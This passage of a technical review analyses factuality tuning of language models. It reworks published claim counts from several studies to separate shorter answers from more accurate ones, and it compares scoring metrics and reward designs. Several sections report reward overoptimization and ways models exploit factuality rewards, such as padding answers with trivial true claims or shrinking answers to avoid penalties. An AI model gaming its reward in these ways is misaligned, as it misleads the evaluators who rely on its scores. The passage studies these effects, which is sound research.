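Yuan and colleagues also tested whether pairs with a larger gap in FActScore make better training data. They sorted their pairs into three groups of equal size, with gaps of up to 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and above 0.2. Each group had at most 910 pairs if all three came from the original 2,730 (calculated). Training on the middle group gave the best results on the out-of-domain tests, and the widest gaps didn't reliably help.

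Evaluator noise could explain why pairs with the narrowest gaps are weak. Llama-2's biographies average 33 claims, so a gap of 0.1 is about three claims. If the evaluator misjudged 15% of claims at random, the measured gap between two equally accurate answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 (calculated). Many pairs in the first group would then be in the wrong order.

Noise can't explain why the pairs with the widest gaps didn't work best. Yuan and colleagues suggest that tuning works on the knowledge inside the model, while the gap measures agreement with an outside source. A wide gap may often arise when the model is mostly guessing about a person and one sample happens to guess better than the other. Such a pair looks informative by its score but teaches the model little it can use on other people. This explanation is plausible, but their charts cover only one model and a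 biography test of 44 people.

### New topics against more questions per topic

Gu and colleagues reduced their training data in two ways. One series kept all three questions per topic but used fewer topics, and the other kept all 2,682 topics but used fewer questions per topic. All scores are ANAH-v2 precision on the same 177 test questions, on which the untuned model scored 49.2%.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each | Advantage of all topics |
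| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,682 | 65.0% (894 topics) | 69.0% (one question each) | 4.0 points |
| 5,364 | 71.6% (1,788 topics) | 73.0% (two questions each) | 1.5 points |
| 8,046 | 77.5% (2,682 topics) | 77.5% (three questions each) | same model |

Gu and colleagues conclude that adding topics is more effective than adding questions, because adding topics raised scores more at each step (6.5 and 6.0 points, against 4.0 and 4.5) and because covering all the topics gave higher scores for the same amount of data. These two reasons are one finding, since both series end at the same model and the one that starts lower must therefore gain more.

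The finding is based on advantages of 4.0 and 1.5 points. In the other experiments, varying the choice of training topics in ways that shouldn't matter shifted scores on this test by about 3 points, so only the first advantage exceeds that variation, and only slightly. A preference for variety is plausible, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

Part of the rise in scores may be the reward overoptimization discussed earlier, because Gu and colleagues scored this experiment only with ANAH-v2 to save resources. When they went from two questions per topic to three, the number of false sentences in the test answers fell only from 164 to 161. The score rose because the number of sentences marked correct went from 444 to 548, a count that includes sentences with no facts in them.

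### Why one study levelled off and the other kept rising

The two findings are easier to reconcile because the studies added different kinds of data. Yuan and colleagues measured data size in pairs, and pairing every two answers about a person can produce thousands of pairs from a few dozen people. Gu and colleagues took one pair from each question, so each increase in data added new questions, and in one series new topics as well. The plateau in FLAME fits this explanation, since its extra pairs came from the same pool of prompts. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that their replication of FactTune-MC was weaker because its training data covered only 50 people, which fits too.

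Starting accuracy also differs. Llama-2's biographies of popular people were already 82% accurate, which leaves little room for improvement, while the ANAH answers started at 49%.

Adding a new person or topic to the training data requires generating and checking new answers, whereas existing answers can be re-paired without further checks because the evaluator has already scored them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports that FActScore uses about 52 searches and 56,000 input tokens per answer. At that rate, ten answers about one new person would take roughly 520 searches and 560,000 input tokens (calculated).

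Neither experiment separates the amount of data from the length of training. Yuan and colleagues describe training for a fixed three passes over the data, so adding pairs also added weight updates. The fall in KUQA accuracy could come from the extra updates rather than the extra pairs.

Training length matters for Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method. They report an average gain of 23.1 points across six sets of prompts, but when Amatya and colleagues ran the method in its original set-up for 400 steps, a tenth of the published number, precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the fact-based Alpaca prompts. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of training length, a study would have to vary the number of people or topics while keeping the number of updates fixed, and score the results with an evaluator that was not used to choose the preference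 pairs.

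## Separating fewer claims from more accurate claims

The number of wrong claims in an answer falls if the answer makes fewer claims, if a smaller share of them is wrong, or both. Several of the tuned models described so far write shorter answers, so some of their reported error reductions may come from making fewer claims. The published claim counts let readers separate the two effects.

### Splitting a fall in the error count

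Let $N$ be the number of claims in an answer and $e$ its error rate, so that the number of wrong claims is $W = N \times e$. With 0 for the model before tuning and 1 for the model after it,

$$\frac{W_1}{W_0} = \frac{N_1}{N_0} \times \frac{e_1}{e_0}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each ratio a share of the change:

$$\text{share from fewer claims} = \frac{\ln (N_1/N_0)}{\ln (W_1/W_0)} \qquad \text{share from a lower error rate} = \frac{\ln (e_1/e_0)}{\ln (W_1/W_0)}$$

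Before FactTune-MC tuning, Llama-1 biographies averaged 13.54 correct and 6.54 wrong claims. Afterwards, they averaged 9.74 correct and 2.42 wrong claims. The total number of claims and the error rate each fell to 61% of their original values, so they contributed about equally to the 63% drop in wrong claims.

Mask-DPO cut wrong claims per biography from 31.57 to 15.24. Without logarithms, the share of this fall due to shorter length depends on the order of the calculation. It is 84% if the change in length is applied first and 72% if the change in error rate is applied first. With logarithms, the share is 78% in either order.

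The table applies the split to the counts published in Tian et al., Lin et al., Gu et al., and Yuan et al. All the counts come from FActScore, and the shares are calculated from pooled counts.

| Tuned model and test | Compared with | Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Share from fewer claims | Share from a lower error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactTune-FS, Llama-2, biographies | SFT model | 20.0 → 22.1 | 6.5 → 2.8 | −12% | 112% |
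| FactTune-FS, Llama-2, biographies | Llama-2-Chat | 27.7 → 22.1 | 6.3 → 2.8 | 28% | 72% |
| FactTune-FS, Llama-2, medical | SFT model | 16.9 → 16.3 | 6.2 → 3.0 | 5% | 95% |
| FactTune-MC, Llama-1, biographies | SFT model | 20.1 → 12.2 | 6.5 → 2.4 | 50% | 50% |
| FactTune-MC, Llama-2, biographies | SFT model | 20.0 → 15.3 | 6.5 → 3.5 | 44% | 56% |
| FactTune-FS on Llama-2-Chat, biographies | Untuned chat model | 27.7 → 24.4 | 6.3 → 4.4 | 35% | 65% |
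| DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Yuan), popular people | Untuned chat model | 39.3 → 39.0 | 5.4 → 3.2 | 1% | 99% |
| Factuality-only DPO, Llama-2 70B, biographies | SFT model | 47.9 → 43.7 | 26.8 → 23.9 | 80% | 20% |
| Factuality-only DPO, Llama-2 70B, Alpaca | SFT model | 45.7 → 36.5 | 29.0 → 19.0 | 53% | 47% |
| Factuality-only DPO, Llama-2 70B, FAVA | SFT model | 47.0 → 35.9 | 25.8 → 15.9 | 56% | 44% |
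| FactTune rerun (Gu), biographies | Untuned chat model | 48.4 → 39.9 | 31.6 → 24.0 | 70% | 30% |
| Mask-DPO, biographies | Untuned chat model | 48.4 → 27.4 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 78% | 22% |

A negative share means that the number of claims rose, which partly offset the reduction in errors. FactTune-FS on Llama-2 made more claims than its SFT model but got fewer wrong, so its entire reduction came from better accuracy. Compared with Llama-2-Chat, the baseline in the abstract, about a quarter of the reduction in wrong claims is due to the chat model's longer biographies. The confidence-based rankings shortened biographies much more than the FActScore rankings did.

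The shares are unreliable when the number of wrong claims hardly changes, and meaningless when it increases. The 80% for factuality-only DPO on biographies, for example, comes from a difference of about three wrong claims in 27. Wrong claims increased with Zhang and colleagues' Self-Eval-SKT on Llama-2-7B. In such cases it is clearer to report the two ratios, which for Self-Eval-SKT are 23% more claims and an 8% lower error rate (calculated).

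The results for FLAME, the full method with both kinds of pair, depend heavily on the baseline and the test set. When FLAME is compared with standard DPO, making fewer claims accounts for 44% of the fall in wrong claims on biographies, 48% on Alpaca and 37% on FAVA. Compared with the factuality-aware SFT model that its preference training started from, FLAME made 46% more wrong claims on biographies, 8% fewer on Alpaca and about the same number on FAVA (all calculated). Biographies grew by 38% in that comparison, and their error rate also rose slightly.

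The share of the error reduction that comes from making fewer claims also depends on the evaluator. On the ANAH questions, fewer claims account for 78% of Mask-DPO's reduction when measured with FActScore, but 26% when measured with ANAH-v2, which counts sentences.

### Longer answers with fewer claims

An answer's length is a poor substitute for its number of claims. Lin and colleagues report the average answer length for four of their 70B models but don't give the unit. It is probably characters, because the SFT model's biographies would then have about one claim per 25 characters, which fits sentences with four or five claims each.

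| Model | Alpaca Eval, all prompts | Biographies | Alpaca, fact-based | FAVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 897 | 1,221 | 969 | 912 |
| SFT model + standard DPO | 1,470 | 1,494 | 1,586 | 1,540 |
| SFT model + factuality-only DPO | 1,160 | 1,166 | 1,192 | 1,104 |
| SFT model + both kinds of pair | 1,474 | 1,395 | 1,528 | 1,422 |

Factuality-only DPO made FAVA answers 21% longer but reduced the number of claims in them by 24%. On the fact-based Alpaca prompts, length rose by 23% and claims fell by 20%. In both cases, claims per character fell by over a third (calculated). The extra text could be explanation, which a reader may welcome, or hedging and filler, but the counts don't show which. A check of answer length alone would have missed the drop in claims.

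Adding factuality pairs to the instruction pairs had a smaller effect, shortening answers on the three factual tests by 4% to 8% and leaving average length across all Alpaca Eval prompts unchanged. Biographies lost 5.6 claims on average, of which 4.7 were wrong. These counts support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the factuality pairs mainly reduce false claims.

### Higher precision through omission

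A lower error rate doesn't prove that a model has gained knowledge. Suppose a biography has 20 correct and 5 wrong claims, and tuning deletes 3 of the wrong ones and 1 of the correct ones. The error rate falls from 20% to 9.5%, and the split attributes 81% of the drop in wrong claims to accuracy, even though the new biography adds no information. The split only separates out the part of the drop that deleting claims at random would have produced, so selectively deleting doubtful claims counts as an accuracy gain.

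A model that only deletes claims can't increase its number of correct claims. FactTune-FS raised Llama-2's correct claims per biography from 13.5 to 19.3, so the tuned model must have added true statements that the SFT model usually left out or got wrong. Those facts may still have been stored in the model before factuality tuning.

Where the number of correct claims fell, the table shows how many were lost for each wrong claim removed. The last column shows the same ratio for a model that drops claims at random, which equals the number of correct claims per wrong claim before tuning. All the figures are calculated from the claim counts.

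| Tuned model, biographies unless stated | Correct claims lost | Wrong claims removed | Correct lost per wrong removed | If dropped at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactTune-MC on Llama-2-Chat | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.72 | 3.40 |
| FactTune-MC, Llama-1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.92 | 2.07 |
| FactTune-FS on Llama-2-Chat | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.40 |
| Factuality-only DPO, Llama-2 70B | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
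| Mask-DPO | 4.7 | 16.3 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Factuality-only DPO, Llama-2 70B, FAVA | 1.2 | 9.9 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| FactTune rerun (Gu) | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Every model did better than random deletion, so each removed claims somewhat selectively. The ranking differs from the one in the earlier table. Most of Mask-DPO's gain came from writing less, but it lost only 0.29 correct claims for each wrong claim it removed, because nearly two-thirds of the untuned model's claims were wrong. FactTune-MC on Llama-2-Chat lost more correct claims than wrong ones. These are net changes, so a model may have added some claims while dropping others.

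### Learning what to leave out

Lin and colleagues give an example of selective omission. Asked for a biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew, whose name they class as rare, the model tuned with standard DPO wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while FLAME wrote a relatively short one. Both wrote detailed, mostly correct biographies of the actor Ji Sung, whose name they class as frequent. The pattern could be weaker across the whole test set, because these two people were hand-picked and the study doesn't report claim counts by fame.

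Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a mechanism that would produce this behaviour. When a fine-tuning example falls outside the pretrained model's knowledge, the model can't learn to answer it from that knowledge, but it can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of answer such examples usually have. They call this kind of answer an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

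They tested this on Llama-2 7B with TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three models:

- One trained on the correct answer to every question. As test questions became less familiar, it gave more and more wrong answers.
- Another trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and on correct answers for the rest. It increasingly said "I don't know" as questions became less familiar.
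- The last trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, spread without regard to familiarity. It declined about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The third model matters most for factuality tuning. Training a model to say less doesn't by itself teach it when to say less. The examples have to link omission to the questions the model can't answer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* reports a weak result for randomly kept claims, which is consistent with this.

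Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. In one set-up, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer and a refusal each lost 3. Guessing could therefore never score worse than refusing, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When a refusal scored 0 instead, answering had a higher expected score only if the model was more than 60% likely to be right (calculated from these scores), and the model increasingly declined unfamiliar questions.

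None of these experiments used DPO on ranked pairs, so applying them here is an inference. If a model has learned little about a person, its most detailed sample will probably contain the most errors, so the vaguer answer in a pair will often be the preferred one. For well-known people, adding detail lowers precision only a little. A model trained on both kinds of pair could learn to write briefly about obscure people and in detail about famous ones, as in the McAndrew and Ji Sung biographies.

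Kang, Wallace and colleagues find in the same paper that a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, is also unreliable on unfamiliar claims. Overrating such claims does more harm than underrating them, so they trained reward models to avoid high scores on unfamiliar inputs. They report that training with these "conservative" reward models produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than training with standard ones. In preference tuning, the evaluator that ranks the answers has the same role, and overrating obscure claims is probably the more harmful error there too.

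### Does tuning change what a model knows?

Gu and colleagues take their experiment with up to 256 samples per question, described earlier, as evidence that it does. Their scores before and after training stayed apart as the number of samples grew, whereas the scores converged in earlier work they cite on mathematical reasoning. The table gives the ANAH-v2 score of the best answer among $N$ samples and the gaps calculated from those scores.

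| Samples per question | Untuned model | Mask-DPO | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% | 16.4 |
| 32 | 76.3% | 90.5% | 14.2 |
| 64 | 76.9% | 92.8% | 15.9 |
| 128 | 79.4% | 93.5% | 14.1 |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% | 13.1 |

The absolute gap between the two models' error rates narrows slowly after 16 samples, but the relative gap is wider with 256 samples than with one. The tuned model's error rate is 44% lower than the untuned model's with one sample and 69% lower with 256 (calculated). Gu and colleagues are right that the untuned model doesn't match the tuned model even with 256 samples.

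The experiment selects the answer with the highest share of correct sentences, which favors short answers. In the main test, the untuned model averaged 5.3 sentences per answer and the tuned one 4.0. If each sentence had a 70% chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer would be fully correct 15% of the time at 5.3 sentences and 24% of the time at 4.0 (calculated). The model with shorter answers would keep its lead over many samples even without new knowledge, so a persistent gap could come from either.

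*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a medical model trained by reinforcement learning with a factuality reward. The team used probes to estimate which claims the model internally represents as true and compared these estimates with the claims it wrote. Among claims that a fact-checker refuted, the share that agreed with the model's internal representation rose to 44.9% after training. The remaining errors were thus less often false claims written despite a correct internal representation. The team concludes that the training mainly kept the model within its existing knowledge and added no new knowledge.

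That conclusion fits the forced-choice results on short questions better than Gu and colleagues' reading does, because DPO brought no gain on those questions. But the Baichuan model differed in training method and subject, and a probe only estimates the knowledge a model contains.

### Is saying less a fault?

Whether leaving out an uncertain claim improves a response depends on how much harm a wrong claim does the reader. Suppose a correct claim has value 1 and a wrong one has value $-c$. A claim with probability $p$ of being right is then worth making when $p > c/(1+c)$. If a wrong claim does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, as it might in a reply about drug doses, the threshold is 80%.

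On this view, leaving out a guess about an obscure person's birth year is the desired result. At $c = 1$, every trade in the earlier table was worth making except FactTune-MC on Llama-2-Chat. At $c = 2$, all seven were.

Omissions still matter for two reasons. First, some claims are more important than others, so a medical answer that leaves out the one warning sign that should send a patient to hospital is worse than its claim count suggests. Second, the reader may not notice that something is missing. A biography that omits a birth year without saying so can get the same FActScore as one that admits the year is uncertain, though only the second lets the reader know to look elsewhere. Preference pairs ranked by precision therefore don't train the model to prefer the second.

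### Scores that count omissions

Precision has a value of $c$ built into it. Adding a claim raises an answer's precision, on average, only if the claim is more likely to be right than the answer's average claim. At 80% precision, even a claim with a 75% chance of being right lowers the score on average. This 80% threshold is equivalent to penalizing a wrong claim four times as much as rewarding a correct one.

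F1@K, the LongFact score described earlier, adds a reward for the number of correct claims. With $C$ correct claims, and as long as $C$ is no larger than the target $K$, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2C}{N+K}$$

Applied to the average counts for FactTune-MC on Llama-1 biographies, it gives different verdicts for different targets (all calculated).

| Measure | SFT model (13.54 correct of 20.08) | FactTune-MC (9.74 correct of 12.16) |
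| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 67.4% | 80.1% |
| F1@10 | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| F1@20 | 67.6% | 60.6% |

The tuned model has the higher F1 when $K$, the number of facts the reader wants, is about ten, and the lower F1 when $K$ is twenty. The ranking reverses at a $K$ of about 12. Reporting F1 at a single $K$ therefore sets the same target length for every answer, whether the subject is a minor footballer or a head of state.

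F1@K can also reward guesses too much. Under its formula, adding a claim raises the score whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so an answer with an F1 of 60% gains from a claim only 31% likely to be true. In terms of $c$, the penalty for a wrong claim is then less than half the reward for a correct one. Training on precision can encourage short answers, but training on F1 encourages long ones, which fits the large rise in claims in Huang and Chen's FactAlign models.

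Neither measure identifies which facts are missing. That requires a list of what a good answer to the particular question should contain.

### Rewards designed against shrinking answers

Two studies from 2026 build such protection into training. Both use reinforcement learning instead of a fixed set of ranked pairs. A model trained this way can find ways to exploit its reward that no one anticipated, so answers shrink more drastically in these studies. For fixed pairs, Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, pairing only answers of nearly equal length.

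*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes from the group whose December 2025 models also wrote shorter long-form answers. Each training question has a rubric of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a rubric, and a third model merged the drafts. An answer earns up to 0.8 in coverage for the required points, and the optional points add up to 0.2 only if it covers every required one. An answer with four of five required points and all the optional ones scores 0.64, while one with all five required points and half the optional ones scores 0.9.

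They then trained Qwen3-4B with five rewards. The "grounding" reward is 1 if every factual sentence has support from a supplied document or general knowledge, and 0 otherwise. The generic reward adds bonuses for the number of supported sentences and for beating the untrained model's answer in a comparison. The first three result columns are averages over four factual tests. The last is the share of creative-writing prompts on which a judge preferred the model to a fixed rival.

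| Reward | Answers fully grounded | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Grounding + generic bonuses | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Grounding + rubric | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Grounding + rubric + comparison | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
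| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but the answers had over a quarter fewer factual sentences and much less coverage. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues favour the reward that combines all three parts. It improved on the untrained model on every reported measure, but its gain in grounding was less than half of that from rewarding grounding alone.

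The same pattern appeared in a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In early runs with the grounding reward, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short answers. The exact figures for this model are unreliable because the paper's main table doesn't match the averages of its results on the four tests. The results for the grounding-only and generic rewards are swapped between the two, and the favoured reward gives 45% fully grounded answers in the averages but 38% in the main table.

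Another odd result is lost in the Qwen averages. On biographies written from memory, the test closest to the studies in earlier sections, coverage fell from 39% for the untrained model to between 4% and 5% under every reward, including the rubric-only one (averaging the two judges). Wang and colleagues set this test aside because it depends on what the model knows, but that doesn't explain why coverage fell. Either all five rewards damaged the model's recall of people, or the untrained model was tested under different conditions.

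This test accounts for 70% of the drop in coverage under the grounding-only reward. Without it, coverage under that reward falls only from 48% to 43%, while the favoured reward raises coverage to 65% (calculated). The evidence for rubric rewards is therefore stronger for answers based on a supplied document than for answers from memory.

*Baichuan-M3* describes how a reward based on claim counts fails in medical answers. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the error rate, $W/N$, from the reward for a good answer. According to the paper, a model can exploit this in two ways. It can add true but trivial claims, so that 5 wrong claims in 25 become 5 in 50, which halves the error rate without removing any errors. It can also make fewer claims, which reduces the penalty but removes useful content.

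Their redesigned reward groups claims that mean the same thing and counts each group once. It weights each claim by its similarity to the sentences of the answer, so that errors in the main content should be penalized more heavily. It also scales the factuality penalty by the answer's score on the medical task, which a checklist grades from 0 to 1. With their published settings, an answer scoring 0.80 receives about 8% of the full penalty and one scoring 0.90 about 92% (calculated). The model can therefore learn to give complete answers before errors are penalized heavily.

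The results table compares the final 235-billion-parameter model with a version trained without the factuality reward. HealthBench grades medical answers against checklists, so it penalizes omissions.

| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the redesigned reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

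The share of refuted claims fell by 48% and the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate comparison during training, the simple penalty reduced errors by about as much but severely lowered the HealthBench score, a loss the redesign was meant to avoid.

In principle, the protection against padding seems weaker than the scaled penalty. Each claim is weighted by its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer, so a trivial fact stated in its own sentence would get a high weight. Grouping removes repetition, but a model could still add many different trivial facts. The team also did not publish claim counts for the two versions, so readers can't tell from the split whether the 48% came with longer or shorter answers.
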